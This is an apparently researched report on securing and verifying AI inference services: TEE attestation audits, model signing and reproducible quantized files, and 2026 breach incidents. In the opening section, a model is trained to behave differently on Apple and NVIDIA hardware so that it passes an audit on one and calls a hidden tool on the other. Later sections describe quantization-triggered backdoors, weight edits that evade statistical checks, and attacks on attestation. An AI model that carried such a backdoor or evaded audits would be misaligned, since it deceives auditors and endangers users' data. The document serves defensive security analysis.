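Such a small difference would rarely matter in an ordinary model, but CertiK trained a model in which it does. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, to request a tool. They then trained a part of the network that depends on the tiny values to suppress that request. The suppression works on the A100, but on the Mac the tiny values become zero and the request goes through. CertiK also used the method to test whether a model with identical weights could refuse a request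 on one machine and answer it on the other.

An auditor who tested this model only on an A100 could approve it, and its signature would remain valid on the Mac, where it behaves differently. The attacker has to train or modify the weights, so the example's provider is safe from this attack if the model's developer is honest and the signature check works. The demonstration compared Apple and NVIDIA hardware, so it does not show that the attack would work between two NVIDIA GPUs.

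CertiK advises auditing a model on the system where it will run. With remote attestation of the GPU and software, an auditor can test on the same combination that the provider uses. Limiting the agent's tools helps even when the audit misses something. In both of CertiK's runs, the agent had permission to execute commands on the local computer. Without that permission, the hidden request could not have opened the calculator on either machine.

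## What audits of attested AI services found

Laboratory attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop defeat the hardware behind remote attestation. Auditors of AI services have mostly found mistakes in the surrounding software, and an attacker could have exploited several of these mistakes without defeating the hardware.

In early 2025, two security firms audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features in WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers cannot read them, but a model has to read a chat to summarise it. Meta runs the model in TEEs that use AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Meta promises that sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else", so the possible attackers include Meta's own staff.

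Six consultants from Trail of Bits, one of the two firms, analysed the design, tested the infrastructure and read the code, according to CyberInsider (2026). Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 12 weeks of work and 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The firm delivered a draft on 4 March 2025, checked Meta's fixes twice that spring and delivered its final report in August. Its April 2026 blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, explains the main findings.

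Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in an appendix to the report. Meta therefore at least partly fixed every issue of high or medium severity, but CyberInsider overstates this by saying that Meta addressed every issue.

### Inputs outside the measurement

WhatsApp's protected software loaded some of its configuration files after the machine had taken its measurement. These files contained environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library of code before its own. An insider at Meta could have pointed this variable to a malicious library that sent every message to a secret server. The attestation would still have passed because the measured files were unchanged.

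Meta now allows only letters, digits and a few symbols such as dots and dashes in these settings, and its software checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. This works as long as the filter catches every harmful setting. Including the settings in the measurement would have revealed any change, but Meta would then have needed a new reference value whenever it adjusted a setting.

The cloud host could also have attacked through the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor gives a virtual machine at startup to describe the available hardware and how to use it. WhatsApp's measurement did not cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device that reads and writes any part of memory. The virtual machine would have processed the tables and given the device access to its protected memory, including messages and encryption keys. Memory encryption would not have prevented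 this, because the virtual machine itself would have granted the access.

Meta wrote its own bootloader, which checks signatures on the tables as the machine starts. Tampering with the tables now changes the measurement, so a client can detect it.

Trail of Bits concludes that developers must either measure each piece of data a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. In the invoice service, this applies to the chat template and the list of approved suppliers as well as the weights.

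### Evidence the client accepted too easily

AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware behind SEV-SNP, and researchers have published attacks that extract keys from older versions. A client therefore needs to check how recent a machine's firmware is. WhatsApp's client took the patch level from the attestation report, which the firmware itself generates. An attacker who had compromised an old version could put a newer patch level in the report.

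AMD also records the patch level in the certificate for the chip's signing key. AMD signs the certificate, so compromised firmware cannot forge this record. WhatsApp's client now checks the reported patch level against the certificate and rejects machines below a minimum level. The minimum is in the app's source code, so a dishonest server cannot lower it, although Meta, which writes the app, could.

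Another high-severity issue was that WhatsApp's attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client, so the client could not tell whether a report was fresh. An attacker who broke into one TEE once and copied its attestation report and TLS keys could then set up a server anywhere and present the same report to every WhatsApp user who connected. Stealing the keys for one TLS session normally exposes only that session, but here a single break-in would have given the attacker lasting access to new users' messages.

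Meta responded by putting the random number from the client's TLS handshake into every report. This stops an attacker from reusing old evidence, but Sardar's group later showed that it does not stop an attacker from relaying new evidence from a genuine machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Meta's system among those affected by diversion attacks. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger link, in which the evidence covers a value derived from the handshake messages.

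Daniel Kang's group found similar gaps elsewhere. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, the group audited six TEE-based systems for AI inference and identified nine recurring classes of failure. Kang gives three examples of what a successful check could miss:

- **The wrong model.** Verification could pass even though the model did not match the one the user expected, as when a provider swaps in the 8-bit version.
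- **Different generation settings.** These settings control how a model produces text, such as how random its word choices are and how long an answer can be. A provider could save computing time by shortening the limit, and the model might then stop before it had compared the whole invoice with the order.
- **Unconnected chips.** Some checks did not require evidence that the processor and GPU had taken part in the same inference. If the approved software did not check the GPU either, a provider could show evidence from a protected GPU and send the invoices to an unprotected one. In TEE.fail, the researchers needed a forged processor report to do this, but here the provider would not have to steal a key.

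The hardware can produce correct evidence in all of these cases. The customer's software has to compare that evidence with everything the customer cares about, including the model and its settings, and reject the connection if anything is missing.

Clients can also fail to detect when a server treats them differently from others. WhatsApp sends requests through a relay run by Fastly so that Meta does not learn who sent them. Trail of Bits found that Meta could undermine this anonymity by changing the encryption keys that clients use. In attacks of this kind, the server typically gives one user a unique key and can then link any request that uses it to that user. Because the key is valid, the user's app could detect the attack only by comparing its key with other users' keys, as with a log that shows different roots to different people.

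### Mistakes inside the protected program

The approved program may be unsafe even when the measurement covers everything and the client checks it. For example, the program may copy prompts into a log that the host can read.

Other weaknesses come from software that makes TEEs easier to use. A TEE container lets developers run an existing program in a TEE without changing its code, but the program still has to get files and network connections through the untrusted host. *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well four of these systems protect the boundary between the program and the host. Three of them, Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, run programs in Intel's SGX, while the fourth, Confidential Containers, puts containers in protected virtual machines.

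A program in SGX can't read a disk directly, so it relies on the data the host's operating system returns. Suppose the program has room for 100 bytes and the host falsely reports that it delivered 1,000. If the container doesn't check the number, the program may read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else. The host can also replace an encrypted file with an old copy, without decrypting either one. The old copy decrypts normally, so the invoice agent might use a supplier list that still contains an account the customer removed last month.

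Liu and colleagues built a tool, TBouncer, that tests the boundary between the TEE and its host from both sides and compares what happens inside the TEE with what is visible to the host. They examined requests to the operating system, encrypted storage and network traffic, and the software that starts and manages containers. They found six ways to attack these systems and twelve new bugs, three of which received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Some of the bugs could corrupt memory, cause old data to be accepted or stop a service from working.

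Three of the four systems use SGX, so the total number of bugs is weak evidence about the provider's TDX virtual machine. Confidential Containers is closer to the provider's setup. It supports ordinary programs more easily, but it puts a whole operating system inside the TEE, so the customer has to trust much more code.

Developers also make basic mistakes in the programs they write for TEEs. In *What You Trust Is Insecure*, Niu, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 241 open-source projects, 149 using Intel SGX and 92 using TrustZone, a TEE for ARM chips. They started with 1,547 GitHub repositories and removed tutorials, projects with fewer than ten stars and those without real TEE code. They found at least one insecure practice in 61 of the 241 projects (25.3%).

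| Insecure practice | Projects |
|---|---|
| Fixed encryption keys or initialisation vectors in the code | 25 |
| Secrets written to logs | 19 |
| Missing checks on input | 11 |
| Inadequate checks of identity or attestation | 6 |

These counts add up to 61, although Niu and colleagues say that projects often had several problems. If so, the sum should be higher than 61, so the breakdown may count only one problem per project.

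An initialisation vector is a value that must be different for each message encrypted with the same key. A project called BI-SGX always set it to zero. Its encryption method, AES-GCM, combines each message *m* with a stream of bits *s* that depends on the key and the vector:

*c* = *m* ⊕ *s*

The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If two messages use the same key and vector, they also use the same *s*, which cancels out when someone combines the encrypted versions:

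*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

An attacker who knows the contents of one invoice could therefore decrypt another, up to the length of the first, even though the key never left the TEE.

Another project printed encryption keys in its debug output, where the untrusted operating system could read them. Developers often turn on debug output for testing and forget to turn it off. A third project was software for a home router, and its code inside the TEE copied a private key into memory without checking the key's size.

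The figure of a quarter is not a good estimate for commercial AI services. Only 12% of the projects protected AI models, while the largest group, 30%, protected connected devices such as routers. The sample included prototypes but no projects built for protected virtual machines. Niu and colleagues also looked only for common bad practices, so the share of projects with some security flaw could be higher.

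### Where the hardware did its job

In the environment-variable and ACPI attacks, an AMD processor would have measured the approved software correctly and signed an accurate report. The mistake was leaving important inputs out of the measurement. The cases from Kang's audit did not depend on a fault in the chip either, because the client failed to ask for enough evidence.

WhatsApp's patch-level and freshness problems fit this pattern less well. An attacker would first have needed to compromise old firmware or break into a TEE. The client's mistake made that attack much more useful by hiding the old firmware or letting the attacker keep using stolen evidence. Better client checks would have limited the damage but not prevented the initial attack.

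Software mistakes are easier to repair than the memory encryption in existing processors. Trail of Bits delivered its second review of Meta's fixes less than three months after its draft report. Meta introduced an automated build process that verifies provenance. It also now publishes the identities of authorised machines in outside logs, which partly defends against the kind of forged evidence TEE.fail produces.

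### What an audit can miss

An audit covers a particular version of a system, and a later update can introduce a new fault. The security firm NCC Group (2025), which also audited WhatsApp's system, explains that Cloudflare keeps public logs of signed items, including the TEE software images and hashes of the model's prompts. An outsider can use these logs to notice that Meta has released a new image, but not to tell whether an auditor has examined it. Auditors could examine the images more easily if they could rebuild them from source, but Trail of Bits says Meta's images are not yet fully reproducible.

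Imamura's attestable audit, which ties test results to the source of the running software, could help with updates, because a developer could run fuzzing (feeding a program many unusual inputs), code scanners, AI code reviewers and formal tools on every release. But automated tests would not replace consultants who question the design, and tests that don't cover ACPI tables will leave them unchecked in every version.

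Auditors also find only the problems they look for or happen to notice, so the number of findings doesn't show how many flaws remain. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's evidence lacked freshness and reviewed the fix, but according to Sardar's group it did not find the relay attacks. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the system and reported 21 findings. heise online's *Writing Help* adds these to Trail of Bits' 28 for a total of 49, though some may describe the same problem.

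Trail of Bits says developers could have caught many of the issues through negative testing, or deliberately giving a system bad inputs or making its parts behave incorrectly. But a service could pass all five tampering tests in NVIDIA's deployment template and still have the four WhatsApp faults described here, because none of those tests adds a harmful setting, alters a hardware table, fakes a patch level or replays an old report.

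An audit can cover less than its title suggests. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) on Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI tasks from mobile devices in the cloud, covers the overall architecture and selected components. It describes a weakness in the relay that hides users' internet addresses. Someone who studied traffic timing might be able to undo that protection. The auditors considered their overall coverage reasonable but noted limits for several components, including attestation and encryption between the front-end services and the model server.

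Smaller providers may have had much less professional scrutiny. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) reports knowing of only one professional audit of the software behind several attested services: zkSecurity's 2025 review of Dstack, which NEAR AI and Phala use in their systems. Volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI and Venice, a reseller of private AI services, also missed serious weaknesses.

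## Counts of what is signed and what outsiders can check

Researchers can count how many public files have signatures, and how many come with enough information for an outsider to repeat the steps that produced them. These counts can cover millions of files, but they provide much less detail about each one than an audit provides about the single service it examines.

### Signing rates in four registries

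*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counts signatures on four sites that distribute software and models. It covers 2015 to 2023 and leaves out packages with fewer than five versions. The table gives its results for 2023.

| Registry | What it distributes | Signed | Valid, of those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
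| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Hugging Face users sign commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project, so the study counted commits instead of finished models. Of 2.02 million commits in 2023, about 1,240 had a signature and 296, or roughly one commit in 6,800, had a valid one. Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues had to rely on the site's own verification results and could not find out why the other signatures failed.

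Maven Central has required signatures since 2005. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the signing rate fell. In May 2023, it dropped support for the type of signature it had been accepting. Docker Hub's signing tool cannot upload a faulty signature, so every signature was valid, but few people used the tool. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that mandates increase the number of signatures and dedicated tools improve their quality. This comparison assumes that the registries are otherwise alike, and only one of them has a mandate. PyPI's decline is somewhat better evidence because it followed a change within a single registry.

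Signing rates did not visibly change in response to the SolarWinds attack or the government guidance that followed it. Outside Maven Central, a package was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier version had one. The study suggests that the first signature may be the hardest, but people who sign once may also just care more about security.

There appears to be no newer count of signed models. The 2024 study predates OpenSSF's format for signing whole models, so its 0.1% does not measure how many developers use that format. NVIDIA, IBM and others have adopted it, but their announcements do not show what share of all models is signed.

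Newer figures exist for ordinary software. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the year's uploads included a signed provenance statement, which it calls an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) gives 2.0% to 6.6% for PyPI and three similar registries. It counts each package once, by its latest release, whereas PyPI counts every upload, so a project that publishes every week is counted many times in PyPI's figure.

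Automation probably explains much of PyPI's growth. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) told developers that they would probably not have to change anything if they already used Trusted Publishing, a system that lets an automated build job upload a package without a stored password. More than 20% of uploads in 2025 came through that system. Docker Hub's tool, by contrast, worked only if someone turned it on. A tool that signs by default can therefore raise the quantity of signatures too.

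### Signatures that nobody chose to make

Automatic signing also makes signing rates harder to interpret. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits made with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. But GitHub automatically signs commits when someone edits or merges files through its website. Two platform keys, one of them GitHub's, account for 95.9% of the links between authors and keys in the data. About half of the 62.6 million authors had signed commits only through a platform, and 0.74% had a signing key of their own.

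*On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma, Karmakar and colleagues, 2025) counted signed commits in 60 popular repositories from April 2020 to the end of 2024. Of 869,437 commits, 33.27% had a correct signature. Excluding commits made by bots or through GitHub's website left 399,520, of which only 9.65% were correctly signed. For the database Redis, this exclusion reduced the number of correctly signed commits from 2,784 to one. Security projects had the highest rate, 28.35%, and machine-learning projects the lowest, 2.55%.

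An automatic signature still shows that GitHub made the commit for someone logged in to a particular account. As with Sigstore, however, an attacker who takes over the account gets the same signature.

Outsiders can't check many of the personal signatures either. Mockus counted signatures without verifying them, then looked up a random sample of 398 personal keys on a large public key server. The server had 78 of them, and only 39 of those listed an e-mail address that matched the commit's author.

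A future count of signed models could have the same problem. OpenSSF describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs models "behind the scenes" as their authors upload them. If Hugging Face did this, its signing rate could rise from almost zero to almost 100% without any developer examining a file more carefully.

### The file that people run

Even if every developer signed every model, many users would be running a different file because they use quantized versions. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, as in the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the model in the invoice example. Often a volunteer, not the developer, makes and publishes these versions. Hugging Face (2026) writes that individuals and small groups who do this kind of work now steer "a meaningful portion" of what typical users can run.

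A common format for such files is GGUF, used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Many GGUF files store the weights in small blocks. Each block has a scale *s*, and each weight *w* becomes a small whole number *q*, so that *w* is roughly *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which the program later reads as 0.14. In simplified form, the quantization program looks for the scale that minimises

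Σ *c*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *s* *q*ᵢ)²

The numbers *c*ᵢ show how much each weight matters. They come from an importance matrix, which is computed by running the model on sample text.

The developer's signature does not cover the quantized file. If the invoice provider downloads a volunteer's 4-bit file and serves it on an attested machine, the customer can learn that file's hash but cannot compare it with e4d9, the root hash the developer signed.

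An outsider tracing a modified model first has to know which model it came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face had a named base model. Some of the rest were presumably original models with no base. Naming a base model also doesn't prove that the new file is a faithful copy of it.

### None of 198 files recorded enough

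Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many popular quantized files an outsider could make again from the source. They call this share the Independent Verifiability Rate:

IVR = files that an outsider can re-derive bit for bit / files examined

In August 2026, a study sampled the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, so the study scored one file from each of the remaining 198 repositories, which came from 61 publishers. To pass, a repository had to make the full-precision weights and any importance matrix available, and record the version of the quantization program and the environment it was compiled in, such as the compiler and processor type.

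None of the 198 passed, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a check of the file alone was bound to fail. Publishers could have put the information on their model cards, but a search of all 198 cards found only 19 that named the llama.cpp release and none that named the compiler or processor type.

The zero therefore measures what publishers record, and many of the files may still be reproducible. For 148 of the 198, the source weights and importance matrix were available in principle. The number falls to 111 if the full-precision GGUF file must be in the same repository. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the build environment affects the result.

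Ordinary software does much better. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a version of Linux, where more than 96% of packages come out identical when the project builds them twice under deliberately different conditions. That test is easier in one respect because Debian's testers have all the inputs.

### Seven of eight files, with two more settings

Liu and Tsai then tried to re-derive eight files from four of the repositories. All four belong to one publisher, which discloses more than most by providing the full-precision weights and the importance matrix and naming the llama.cpp release. They compared the hashes of the weights and left out the descriptive data at the start of each file, where the program records local file paths.

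| Model | File | From the card alone | With the missing settings, x86 | With the missing settings, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8-bit | No | Match | No |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 8-bit | No | Match | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8-bit | No | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit | No | No | No |
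| Qwen2.5-7B | 8-bit | Match | Match | Match |

One missing setting was the exact recipe, meaning the precision of each part of the model. A "4-bit" file usually mixes several levels of precision, and this publisher had kept some parts of the Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits and others at 5, 6 or 8. The card gave only the general type, but the file lists the precision of each part, so a checker can copy the recipe from there. Liu and Tsai tried all 23 available versions of the smallest model. None matched when they used only the named type, but all 23 matched when they used the exact recipe.

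The other setting controls whether a processor computing *a* × *b* + *c* rounds twice, after the multiplication and again after the addition, or only once, at the end. For example, if the processor keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 when it rounds twice and 0.0088 when it rounds once. Such a difference can lead the program to choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored weights.

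By default, the program rounded once on the Arm machine, an Apple M4, and twice on the x86 machine, so only the recipe was missing on x86. In a separate test of four file types, three came out differently on the two machines, and all four matched after Liu and Tsai turned off single rounding. The change did not measurably affect the model's quality. As of September 2026, the proposal to make it llama.cpp's default was still open.

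The two extra failures on Arm were harmless, because all-zero blocks were stored with different codes that have the same numerical value. The failure with the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file is more serious. The publisher made it with an older llama.cpp release that adapts the program to the processor it is compiled on, and none of six attempts matched it. Better records would help with new files, but the publisher may no longer know the details for an old one.

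A checker can sometimes check a file without a record by guessing. The three 4-bit Qwen3.5 files matched on x86 with the default settings, so at least three of the 198 sampled files can be checked this way, but nobody has measured how many others can.

The importance matrix is harder to replace. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same model and sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors (the arrays that hold the weights). Publishers therefore have to release the exact matrix they used.

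### Why signing the smaller file is not enough

The volunteer could sign the quantized file. The invoice provider would then know who made it, but not whether the conversion was faithful, because a dishonest volunteer can also sign a file with a backdoor. To connect the file to the developer's signature, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

This comparison works only if honest conversions match, because otherwise a checker who finds a difference cannot tell rounding from tampering. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate the two. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, they found that an attacker could make small, evenly spread changes to about two million weights, nearly 0.2% of the quantized weights examined, without exceeding the variation between honest builds.

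A few well-chosen changes are more dangerous. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the stored numbers for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the change. The attack failed on another prompt, "two plus two equals". For the invoice agent, though, one such change favouring "approve" might be enough. Comparing hashes exactly would detect any of these edits.

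Checking only part of the file would not save much work. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of the size a checker would test. If an attacker has altered 100 of them, a checker needs to test about 810,000 random blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The checker would also have to download all the original weights to confirm that the inputs were genuine.

### What the volunteer would sign instead

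Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion:

- the hash of the full-precision weights;
- the recipe for each part of the model;
- the hash of the exact importance matrix;
- the version of the quantization program and its build environment, including the rounding setting;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other descriptive data.

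Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. The invoice provider could then look up the results instead of repeating the conversion itself. At least one rebuilder would have to be honest, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

The manifest starts from the publisher's full-precision GGUF file, which is a conversion of the developer's release. For one model, Liu and Tsai also repeated that conversion and got identical bytes. A rebuilder who can do this can follow the chain back to the files the developer signed.

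An honest conversion can still produce a harmful model. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, an attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization. Every rebuilder would get the same harmful file and report a match. The manifest would likewise record a maliciously chosen importance matrix without showing that it was malicious.

The experiments cover only llama.cpp's quantization on CPUs. Quantization methods that run on GPUs may not give repeatable results, so Liu and Tsai suggest remote attestation of the conversion for those methods. PAL\*M can provide this attestation.

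### Whether anyone checks

A signature protects only users who verify it, and the only available measure of use is low. Docker (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads rely on Docker Content Trust, the system whose signatures were all valid in the 2024 study. Users had to turn the system on, and an ordinary download never contacted it. Docker plans to shut it down completely on 8 December 2026 and recommends newer tools such as Sigstore's. Some users had already moved to those tools, so the figure understates how many check container signatures.

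For models, the gap is often in the software that serves them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters. In KServe's usual set-up, a helper program downloads the model after the cluster has approved the container, so a check at admission does not cover the weights. NVIDIA signs its models, but according to Kliukovkin, enforcing those signatures during the download "remains manual". He has proposed that the helper program check each model's hash and signature and reject any model that fails.

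Speed is a weak reason to leave this out. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas hashing it afterwards can add up to 53%. One 140 GB model took 40.7 minutes to download, so hashing it during the download would add less than three seconds.

Counts of signatures don't measure how many attacks signature checking has stopped, because they don't record whether anyone rejected a forgery. A count of rejected files would be more useful, but it would include many honest mistakes. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the Maven Central signatures from 2023 were invalid when tested. Over 99% of the failures involved the public key, most often because it had expired. Users who see that many false alarms may well start to ignore them.

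## What incidents in deployed systems show

Incidents test these controls more directly than counts of signatures do, because each involves an attack on a real system and a later investigation of which controls the attacker faced. In October and November 2026, several companies that run AI models or make software for accessing them reported break-ins. In some cases the relevant control was missing or switched off, and in others it worked as designed but made no difference.

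### Fake secrets in two million prompts

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that his team planted fake secrets in about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys to an empty account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Security engineers call such bait a canary token. If anyone opened the link or tried the keys, the team knew that a person or program had read that prompt, and which service it had gone to.

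The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes an experiment, run from July to November, which found that attackers had stolen data from three inference providers. None of the providers knew until the researchers told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The researchers sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to the provider with the largest breach during a few short periods in late October, with each key in a single request. The thief got every one of those requests, tested some keys within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS in search of files and passwords.

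In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The largest breach included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. Encrypting each prompt with a key that exists only inside an attested TEE would have made those copies unreadable. Ordinary providers don't offer this protection, so their customers have to rely on the provider's promise not to retain data.

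Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where people resell access to models, sellers offered the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand. A planted key reached this seller through a separate routing service, which had forwarded the request to the marketplace without telling the customer. Another seller quietly added about 1,000 tokens to every prompt. Evidence that covers a hash of the model's input, as PAL\*M's does, could reveal such an addition.

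A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net, covers an explanation that the Chinese company MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties. But Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

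An automatic scanner could explain why a link was opened soon after a request, but not another of Moore's findings. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The team had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

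### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, acted within days. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, it said it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It had also removed 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model) from its list of those eligible for zero-retention requests. It removed some of them only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself.

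The list evidently included providers that broke their promises before the review. OpenRouter now wants to run canary tests continually and trace whether providers forward requests to third parties. It will require validation before restoring an endpoint.

Such tests can catch a provider breaking its promise but can't prove that it keeps it, because a thief who never uses a stolen secret sets off no alarm. Planting more keys makes detection more likely, just as rerunning more answers makes it easier to catch a swapped model. If a thief tries one key in twenty, the chance of detection is 5% with a single planted key and about 95% with 60. The invoice customer could plant fake credentials in test invoices without the provider's cooperation, but this would not catch someone who reads the invoices only to learn what the customer's suppliers charge.

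### Phala's TEE in bypass mode

By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Miller reports that they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala's inclusion is surprising because it runs private inference only in TEEs, which should have kept prompts unreadable to an intruder outside them.

The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the trusted execution environment (TEE) was not protecting the prompts. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported a similar problem, in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode.

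The operator had in effect switched off the control, and attestation is partly meant to expose that. It would have done so here only if the evidence covered the bypass setting and someone checked it. WhatsApp's evidence had a similar gap, since it at first omitted environment variables. Most of Phala's traffic came through the OpenRouter gateway, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and none after that. Unless the customer's software encrypts the prompt separately for the machine with the TEE, only the gateway can refuse a server with bad evidence.

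In an earlier incident in June, a flaw in Phala's cloud interface let an attacker add a malicious script to some customers' confidential virtual machines, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). The script ran before the customer's application and may have read secret settings after the machine had decrypted them. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the attacker could change other people's machines. Phala fixed the flaw, reversed the changes and told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets.

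If the script did read those settings, whatever check guarded them let through a machine with an added script. A key broker helps only if it checks everything that can run before the secrets arrive and an outsider cannot use the management interface to approve a change.

Miller notes that TEE providers are overrepresented among the three removals, since together they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. But traffic is a poor basis for this comparison, because a small company can be breached as easily as a large one. Three removals are also weak evidence about whether TEE providers are less secure than others.

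### NEAR AI's attack inside the TEE

On 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source inference server that NEAR AI was running inside its trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, the attacker could run code on one server and could have observed the requests it was processing, including those in confidential mode. The company wrote that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

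Miller describes two mistakes that made the attack possible. SGLang's administrative functions should require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one, so only the company's own proxy protected those functions from the internet. A bug in the proxy then let an outside request through.

Attestation was working but did not help, because the intruder took over the approved software after it had started. A customer who requested fresh evidence during the attack would presumably have received a valid result and sent its invoices. The runtime checks described earlier might not have helped either, since Keylime and IMA miss code that an attacker writes into a running program.

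The service lacked two ordinary controls, a password on the administrative functions and a proxy that blocked access to them. Outsiders could see that the password was missing because NEAR AI publishes its configuration. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August, teemoon noted that the functions required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. But its reviewers missed both the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Because the configuration was public, defenders had about three months to add the missing protection, but attackers could see the same information.

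NEAR AI has fixed the flaw on all its servers, but the old software still has a genuine measurement. A customer whose reference values include that measurement would accept a server running the vulnerable version. Customers who keep their own lists of reference values have to delete the old one.

The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that two days after the attack, NEAR AI had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. It also had not said whether those requests included chats from the Brave browser's assistant, some of which run in NEAR AI's TEEs.

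### Venice's reply key

Venice resells private inference and offers end-to-end encryption, which is supposed to stop Venice itself from reading conversations. In November, a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in how the service protects answers. In Miller's account, a request works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it.
2. It sends a second key, the one for encrypting the answer, alongside the prompt in plain text.
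3. Venice's server rewrites the part of the request that contains this reply key and passes everything on.
4. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer with whatever reply key it received.

An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could substitute their own reply key in the third step, read the answer, and then re-encrypt it with the customer's real key. The customer would notice nothing. KTibow adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would put the customer's prompts into the answer too.

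Attestation would not reveal the substitution because the TEE runs the approved program correctly. The design lacks a binding between the reply key and the rest of the request, a mistake similar to leaving the channel key out of an attestation report. The customer's software could close this gap by encrypting the reply key together with the prompt:

*c* = E(*K*, *m* ‖ *r*)

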